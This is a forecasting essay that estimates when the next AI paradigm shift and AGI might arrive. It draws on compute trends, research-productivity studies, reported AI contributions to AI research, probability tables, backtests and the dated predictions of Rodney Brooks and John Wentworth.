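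If training compute grows fivefold a year, it rises by only about one order of magnitude in a year and a half. If skilled work on long software projects counts as one of the missing capabilities, it arrived far sooner than the rule of one per three orders of magnitude predicts. If only broad competence in unfamiliar situations counts, the rule has not failed, because compute would not rise three orders of magnitude from its 2025 level until about 2029. Either way, developers made most of this progress with methods already on the working list, so it is weak evidence of when the next paradigm will come.

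### How long compute can keep growing

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. Part of that growth will be hard to sustain because it came from longer training runs. Epoch AI found that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year over the same period. There are economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, because a run that started later could use better chips and methods. On the current trend, leading models will reach that limit around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029.

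The leading laboratories have also been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* predicts that they will be unable to keep increasing their share within a few years, after which their compute could grow only about as fast as total chip production. Companies already invest nearly $1 trillion a year in AI, so speeding up production would require dramatic economic changes.

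The table shows how much a slowdown would matter. It uses an assumed rate of one shift per 3.7 orders of magnitude for the working list, and the Jeffreys prior for the probabilities. The last column is for forecasters waiting for an advance as large as the transformer, so it doesn't count human feedback or test-time reasoning as shifts.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Three orders take | Average interval | Chance of a shift within five years | Chance of one as large as the transformer |
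|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (the trend since 2020) | 4.3 years | 5.2 years | 62% | 46% |
| 3.6-fold (runs stop getting longer) | 5.4 years | 6.6 years | 54% | 39% |
| 2.5-fold (recent growth in chip sales) | 7.5 years | 9.2 years | 43% | 30% |
| 2-fold | 10 years | 12 years | 35% | 24% |
| 1.5-fold (better chips, constant spending) | 17 years | 21 years | 22% | 15% |

If growth falls from fivefold to twofold, the average interval more than doubles and the forecast returns almost to the 32% from counting every year equally. Recency weighting would not reflect the slowdown until several years had passed without a shift.

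### Whether more researchers offset harder problems

Intervals can also be measured in research effort. Alexander claims in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that more researchers offset harder problems, which keeps intervals steady. This is exactly true in a simple model where each shift requires the field to double all the research it has ever done. If that total doubles every five years, a shift comes every five years, even though each one takes twice as much work as the last.

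The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which divides the growth rate of a measure of progress by the effective number of researchers. That number is research spending divided by a researcher's wage. Chip density has kept growing by about 35% a year, but sustaining this takes 18 times as many effective researchers as in the early 1970s. Yields of major American crops also grew steadily while research effort rose at least sixfold. According to *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022), the 2020 results imply that research effort across the whole American economy has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

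Similar evidence comes from AI itself. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* describes a 2020 master's thesis by Besiroglu, who compared the number of people writing machine-learning papers with progress on standard tests. In computer vision, research effort grew about tenfold without any visible increase in the rate of progress. He found the same pattern in language processing.

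How well this supports Alexander depends on how fast AI research has grown, and the available measures differ widely. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) cites two. In one, the yearly number of AI publications a little more than doubled between 2010 and 2021, to almost 500,000. In the other, the number of papers published each month doubled about every 23 months and passed 4,000 in 2023.

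If problems in AI get harder at Bloom's 13-year rate, research growth on the slower measure almost cancels this out, and intervals stay nearly constant, as Alexander says. On the faster measure, shifts would become twice as frequent about every 2.2 years. An average interval of five years in 2017 would have shrunk to about four months by now, and several new paradigms would have appeared since 2024. They have not, so either the faster measure overstates the growth in useful research or problems in AI get harder much faster than problems in the economy as a whole.

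Counting papers is a poor substitute for counting researchers, since people can publish more without discovering more. Researchers also duplicate one another's work, especially when failed experiments go unpublished. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?* presents evidence that AI researchers need to know more and more before they can contribute, which would make each new researcher less productive.

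Some economists dispute Bloom's conclusion. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* describes a 2025 study in which Teresa Fort and colleagues counted American breakthrough patents instead of measuring growth. These are patents whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Firms now produce three times as many of them per dollar of research as in 1977. On this view, firms still find good ideas but have more trouble turning them into economic growth.

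A breakthrough patent resembles a paradigm shift more than a percentage increase in crop yields does, because it is a single event that later work builds on. Bloom's measure can show falling productivity even when ideas are no harder to find. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* gives the example of cooks who invent one recipe a year. This is 10% growth when ten recipes exist but only 1% when a hundred do, though the cooks are as inventive as ever. Counting paradigm shifts is like counting the new recipes each year rather than measuring the percentage growth in the total.

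Still, firms file thousands of breakthrough patents, most of them for advances far smaller than the transformer. If large advances in AI had kept pace with research spending in the same way, they should now arrive much more often than in 2017. Alexander's rough constancy fits the record since 2010 better, but he also expects the growth in researchers to make the next wait shorter than Lindy's law predicts. Besiroglu's results give little reason to expect a shorter wait from human researchers alone.

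### AI systems as researchers

Alexander also expects research to enter a faster phase once AI systems can contribute to it. They already do much of the routine work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was contributing eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

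In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, which rates tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of it with full autonomy. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude rate how far AI had automated them. These ratings are not independent evidence, because Anthropic used its own model to assess its own work.

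OpenAI made a related claim the same month in a post called *Research acceleration*. By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" able to complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its research priorities.

None of these figures counts paradigm shifts. Inventing the transformer would make up only a handful of Anthropic's 15,000 tasks, and AI could lead nearly all the others without bringing the next such invention any closer. Anthropic says that "paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart" and that most progress between them is incremental. Claude is best at this incremental work. In a test of making a small training program run faster, its speed-up rose from threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, but Anthropic had chosen the goal and the measure of success.

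Claude's judgement seems to be improving too. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had followed an unproductive lead and asked its models to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen poorly, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. Choosing the next step in an investigation is also much easier than recognising that a whole field should change direction.

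Speeding up routine work would still bring shifts sooner if that work takes up most of the time between them. If building and testing take up 80% of that time, and AI makes them ten times faster while everything else takes as long as before, the whole process becomes 3.6 times as fast. If they take up only half the time, it becomes 1.8 times as fast. Experiments also need compute, which AI researchers cannot produce by thinking faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same point about research in general, where the need for physical experiments can limit progress no matter how much extra thought is available.

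Public benchmark scores do not yet show progress that keeps accelerating. Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year. If AI were increasingly speeding up its own development, the line should have started to curve upwards. METR found faster growth in Anthropic's internal scores since October 2025, but one year of data from one company is too little to tell whether it will last.

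Even a large contribution from AI might shorten only the next few intervals. Suppose each shift requires the field's total research to grow about sixfold, which takes five years when research effort doubles every 23 months. If AI suddenly multiplied the effort by ten, the next shift would come after 1.1 years. But if effort then went back to doubling every 23 months, the two intervals after that would last 3.1 and 4.5 years, and later ones would return to five. The intervals would stay short only if research effort kept growing faster than before, for instance because each generation of AI made the next one better at research.

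## Turning the interval into a forecast and checking it against the record

An average interval gives the chance of another paradigm shift, but anyone forecasting AGI also has to decide how many more shifts it needs and how long developers take to get the full benefit of a new method. The working list gives one shift every 13.8 years with equal weights and one every 5.7 years with a ten-year half-life. The calculations below use these as the slow and fast rates.

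### How many shifts AGI still needs

Opinions on how many more paradigm shifts AGI will require range from none to many. People who expect LLMs to reach AGI through more computing power and training think none are needed. Hassabis says one or two. LeCun's rejection of LLMs implies at least one. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in the comments on his *Predictions Scorecard* (2019) that AI will have to combine many different approaches, and that researchers may not have found any of them yet.

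John Wentworth, who researches how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, thought AGI was about one transformer-sized shift away. In a comment under his post *The Plan 2022 Update* (2022), he compared the models of the previous two or three years with those from before the transformer, and judged that another improvement of that size would take AI at least to human level.

Such counts go out of date. Anyone who said "one more" in 2022 now has to decide whether test-time reasoning, which arrived in 2024, counts as that one. Hassabis spoke in January 2026, so his one or two are in addition to everything already on the working list.

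Let x be the number of years in the forecast divided by the average interval. If shifts arrive at a constant rate, the chance of at least one shift is 1 − e^(−x), and the chance of at least two is 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x). For a five-year forecast at the slow rate, x is 5/13.8, or 0.36.

| Shifts needed | Five years, slow rate | Five years, fast rate | Ten years, slow rate | Ten years, fast rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
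| One | 30% | 58% | 52% | 83% |
| Two | 5% | 22% | 16% | 52% |
| Three | 1% | 6% | 4% | 26% |

The forecast depends more on whether one or two shifts are required than on which of the two rates is used. Hassabis's "one or two" therefore covers very different forecasts. At the slow rate, the chance of seeing the required shifts within five years is 30% if one is needed and 5% if two are.

The figures for two shifts are a little too low because they don't include uncertainty about the rate. If the true rate is higher than the estimate, both shifts are likely to come early. Averaging over the plausible rates with the Jeffreys prior raises the five-year chance of two shifts from 5% to 7% at the slow rate, and from 22% to 28% at the fast one.

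The table also assumes that any shift would provide what is still missing for AGI. The next one might, for example, make AI much cheaper to run without doing so. If only half of all shifts help, useful ones come half as often, and the five-year chance of getting one falls to 17% at the slow rate and 36% at the fast rate.

### The delay before a new method has its full effect

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander expects the next delay to be shorter than the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, because labs already have the computing power. Wentworth put the transformer's delay at two or three years, because he thought transformer models had begun to look impressive by then.

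Brooks expects much longer timescales. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), he says that new research ideas need 10 to 20 years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. Software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread, even though extra copies cost nothing to make. His example is Linux, an operating system begun in 1991 that Microsoft did not adopt until 2012. Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of large-scale use. When a reader suggested that generative AI was shortening these cycles, Brooks replied that everyone makes the "this time is different" mistake.

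Adding all of Brooks's delays to the interval would count some of the time twice. The 10 to 20 years of early research come before the first convincing demonstration, so the gaps between past shifts already include them. The later delays concern how widely people use a technology. They matter a great deal for forecasting mass unemployment or rapid economic growth, but not for forecasting when AGI arrives, because a system could be AGI before many companies adopted it.

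The remaining stage runs from a convincing demonstration to a mature system. Brooks describes something like a gold rush in this stage, with major improvements to the same basic idea about every six months, so his account is compatible with a delay of only a few years.

The right delay also depends on how the forecaster dated past shifts. Two of the last three entries in the working list are dated by product releases, which came after most of the delay had passed, so adding five years to every predicted shift would be too much. Two years is a reasonable compromise, though the experiments needed to develop a very unfamiliar method could take longer.

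With a two-year delay, a shift has to arrive within three years to have its full effect within five. This lowers the chance from 30% to 20% at the slow rate, and from 58% to 41% at the fast one. With a five-year delay, a shift that has not happened yet cannot have its full effect within five years, and the original 30% and 58% become the chances of a full effect within ten years.

### Combining the cases

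Most forecasters are unsure how many shifts AGI needs, but they can give each possible number a weight, calculate the chance of AGI for each, and take the weighted average. The example below uses illustrative weights and a two-year delay.

| Shifts needed | Weight | AGI within five years, slow rate | AGI within five years, fast rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 41% |
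| Two | 30% | 2% | 10% |
| Weighted average | | 20% | 33% |

A forecaster who thinks the two rates equally plausible would average the last row and get 27%.

The 50% in the first row has to come from evidence such as trends in what LLMs can do, because the dates of past shifts contribute nothing to it. Here it roughly follows Alexander's remark that people who expect LLMs to be enough for AGI think it will take three to five years. At the slow rate, this row accounts for half of the total, although it has only a fifth of the weight.

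The rate makes the largest difference, moving the total by 13 percentage points. Lowering the 50% to 30% would reduce it by only four points. A reader closer to Brooks's view would need to add a row for three or more shifts, but that row contributes almost nothing within five years at either rate.

For many decisions, the table is more useful than an average because it shows a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2031. The weights imply an average of 1.1 shifts, and multiplying by 13.8 years gives about 15 years, or AGI in about 2041.

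### Testing the rules on past dates

We can check these methods against the shifts that have already happened. The next table gives the median wait, in years, that three of them would have predicted at four past dates, using only the entries on the working list up to each date.

| Date of forecast | Lindy's law | Equal weights | Ten-year half-life | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 40 | 35 | 155 | 3 |
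| 2012 | 2 | 19 | 11 | 5 |
| 2018 | 1 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| 2023 | 1 | 11 | 5 | 1 |

Recency weighting did better than equal weights at all three dates after 2010. It did far worse in 2007, just before the pace changed. It gave the 1967 shift almost no weight, so its prediction was about 50 times too long.

The method can also forecast too short a wait. In 1968, a ten-year half-life would have given a median wait of less than six years, but the next shift on the list came 42 years later. Recency weighting assumes that the near future will resemble the recent past, so it does worst when the rate of shifts changes. If the burst of shifts since 2010 is ending, today's estimate of 5.7 years is too short, and we would not be able to tell from the dates for years.

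A forecast for every year from 1968 to 2021 is a better test than four hand-picked dates, especially when three of those dates come after 2010. The test leaves out 2010 and 2017 because a shift occurred in each of those years. Each forecast gives the probability of a shift within five years. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, with 1 for a shift and 0 for none. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

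| Method | 1968 to 2009 | 2011 to 2021 | All 52 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy's law | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Equal weights | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Ten-year half-life | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 27% every year | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

The last row is a constant forecast of 27% that ignores the dates. That is the share of these years in which a shift followed within five years, which nobody could have known beforehand. Still, none of the methods clearly beat it.

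Lindy's law has the best total because it nearly always predicts a short wait soon after a shift, and nine of the ten forecasts since 2011 were followed by a shift within five years. The 52 forecasts overlap heavily and effectively test the methods on only three waits, ending in 2010, 2017 and 2022, so small differences in the scores mean little.

Hindsight is a bigger problem, because the test gives forecasters in 2007 a list drawn up in 2026. If the list had also included backpropagation, dated 1986, the half-life method's prediction in 2007 would have fallen from 155 years to 33. A forecaster in 2018 might not have recognised the transformer paper, published in June 2017, as the equal of deep learning. Without the transformer, the three medians for 2018 rise from 1, 14 and 6 years to 8, 21 and 16, which makes all three too long.

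### Rodney Brooks and the "next big thing"

Forecasts that people published at the time avoid this problem. On 1 January 2018, Brooks posted *My Dated Predictions*, a set of forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He added that someone was already working on it and had published papers about it, and that earlier claims to have found it would prove wrong.

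A reader asked Brooks which papers he meant. He answered that researchers publish tens of thousands of AI papers a year, and that one line of that work would eventually succeed, as deep learning had after 30 years of slow progress. Hundreds of other lines had been under way at the same time, he said, and nobody could have predicted which would succeed. He compared this to evolution, where we can predict that creatures will adapt to their environment but not what form they will take.

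In his sixth yearly review, Brooks (2024) declared his prediction correct, saying that the next big thing was large language models, that it had arrived in 2023, and that the transformer paper of June 2017 was the earlier publication he had predicted. He said he had succeeded because every "next big thing" in AI follows a common pattern with similar "time constants", but admitted that he had been lucky with both the date and the paper. He had not foreseen language models, and a year earlier had thought the next big thing might be neuro-symbolic AI, the kind of combination Marcus favours. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) accepted his assessment.

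Brooks was nearly certain that the next shift would fall between 2023 and 2027. Calculated from the start of 2018, a constant rate gives that outcome only a 17% chance if all past shifts count equally, and 24% if they are weighted with a ten-year half-life.

Whether he was right depends partly on how one dates the event. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, a month before his window opened. Brooks answers that the public had noticed it by December but it became the big thing during 2023. This is fair, since he had predicted general agreement and not an invention, but the working list dates it to 2022, just outside the window.

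It is harder to say whether language models are "beyond deep learning", because they are deep networks themselves. Brooks addressed this before he knew the outcome, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*. Learning from unlabelled data, transformers, and large models that developers adapt to many uses all seemed to him to be derivatives of deep learning. He wrote that if the field produced nothing else, he would be terribly disappointed and would probably have to give himself a bad grade.

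Brooks was still unimpressed by language models a year later. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* quotes him as saying that they "may find a niche" but that their novelty would wear off. A year after that, he counted them as fulfilling his prediction.

In 2022 he had also said the prediction was about what would replace deep learning as AI's hot topic. In that sense it succeeded, because language models took over the field's attention at about the time he predicted. As a prediction of a new method, it failed by the standard he set in 2022, although the predicted window runs until the end of 2027. His record is therefore decent evidence that an experienced observer can predict roughly when attention will move on, but much weaker evidence that one can predict when a new method will replace deep learning.

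The episode also weakens the backtest. In January 2022 a specialist with more than 40 years in the field considered the transformer and did not see it as a major new paradigm, so someone counting shifts at the time could easily have left it off the list.

Brooks has since forecast a larger change. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he notes that neural networks still use a simple model of the neuron from 1960, and he expects several candidates to replace it but no clear winner by 2036. The search could speed up, he says, because training now costs billions of dollars and the largest models don't fit on cheap devices. But Brooks thinks people greatly underestimate the time from first laboratory results to a method that works at scale. Lindy's law is consistent with his forecast, giving an 87% chance that a model that has gone 66 years without being replaced will last at least another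 ten.

### John Wentworth's wait for the next transformer

In his late 2022 comment, Wentworth also forecast when the next shift would come. He recalled telling a professor in 2014 or 2015 that deep learning looked like another cycle of hype, which would fade into an "AI winter" before something new came along. Instead, the transformer arrived after about five years, when he would have expected 10 to 15. By late 2022 another five years had passed, and he extrapolated from two data points that the next shift was slightly overdue.

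He also said that if another year or two went by without one, he would conclude it was likely to take much longer. The two statements are consistent if he was unsure which kind of process he was watching, even though the first implies that waiting makes a shift more likely and the second implies that it makes one less likely.

Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to shifts arriving fairly regularly every five years, as in the earlier build-up model, and to shifts arriving at random, every 20 years on average. After two years without a shift, the chance of one in the next two years is 22%. It rises to 27% after four years, as the regular shift comes due, then falls to 21% after seven and 15% after nine, because such a long gap makes the regular process unlikely.

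Wentworth thought the next shift would probably be harder than the transformer, and gave a 20% to 30% chance that AGI was only about five years away. He expected a new paradigm to arrive well before scaling alone reached human level. He also gave perhaps a 5% to 10% chance to a route with no new paradigm, in which many language models become more capable by talking to one another.

Nothing since then has been widely recognized as a shift comparable to the transformer, though test-time reasoning is the best candidate. Wentworth excluded image-generating diffusion models because they did not open up whole new classes of applications, and it is debatable whether reasoning models do. If they don't, the five-year pattern has failed, and by his own rule he should now expect a longer wait.

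That would not settle when AGI will come. AI systems have become much better at long software projects since 2022, mostly through methods already on the working list. Someone who followed only the timing of paradigm shifts would have moved their AGI forecast later while other evidence supported moving it earlier. Wentworth's claim that a shift will come before scaling succeeds is still unresolved, and his five-year scenario runs until about the end of 2027.

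### Writing a forecast that can be scored

Both forecasts are hard to mark because "next big thing" and "transformer-level" have no agreed test. A forecast of the next paradigm shift should name something that a stranger could check, for example:

There is a 30% chance that by 31 December 2031, at least three of the top five developers on the Epoch Capabilities Index will have released a leading model built or trained mainly by a method that no released leading model used in October 2026.

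The 30% is the average of the slow and fast rates with a two-year delay, because the forecast requires several developers to have adopted the method. People could still disagree about what "mainly" means, so the forecaster should decide the likely borderline cases now. For example, a world model that replaced next-word prediction would count, but agents built from today's transformers would not. The forecast should also name a judge other than the forecaster, and a substitute for Epoch AI's index in case Epoch AI stops publishing it.

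Definitions drift even when a forecaster is careful. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks describes a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for technologies that seem to have arrived but do not do what their promoters promised. When he made his predictions, he took a driverless taxi to mean one with no human help. He now accepts services whose remote staff can step in, because the world has "changed out from under me". This made his prediction harder to satisfy, which is to his credit, but it also changed the question. Copying can introduce changes too. His 2019 scorecard gives 2022 as the earliest date for the first driverless taxi service, while his 2022 scorecard gives 2021. A forecaster should keep a dated copy of the predictions that nobody can edit.

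Forecasting the event itself is also safer than forecasting what people will say about it. Brooks predicted that by 2020 the popular press would report that the era of deep learning was over. Less than two years before ChatGPT was released, he marked this prediction as correct, citing *The Economist* among others.

A forecast such as "no earlier than 2028" fails only if the event comes before then, so it counts as correct even if the event never happens. Giving probabilities for several dates avoids this problem. At the slow rate, the chance of at least one shift is 13% within two years, 30% within five and 52% within ten. At the fast rate, the chances are 30%, 58% and 83%. A forecaster who gives all three probabilities can be wrong by expecting a shift too early or too late, and can check the first result after two years.

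One result is weak evidence about which rate is right. In the example, the odds on the fast rate double if the event happens by 2031, and the odds on the slow rate rise by only about a third if it doesn't. Forecasters can learn faster by adding smaller questions that they can score every year, such as whether any leading developer has released a general-purpose model that doesn't use a transformer.

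Forecasters should also write down in advance how they will respond to a quiet period. A forecaster who gives the slow and fast rates equal odds starts with a 44% chance of a shift within five years. After two years without a shift, the chance for the next five years should be 43%, and after five years without one, it should be 41%. The wait alone would therefore not justify halving the estimate after one disappointing year.
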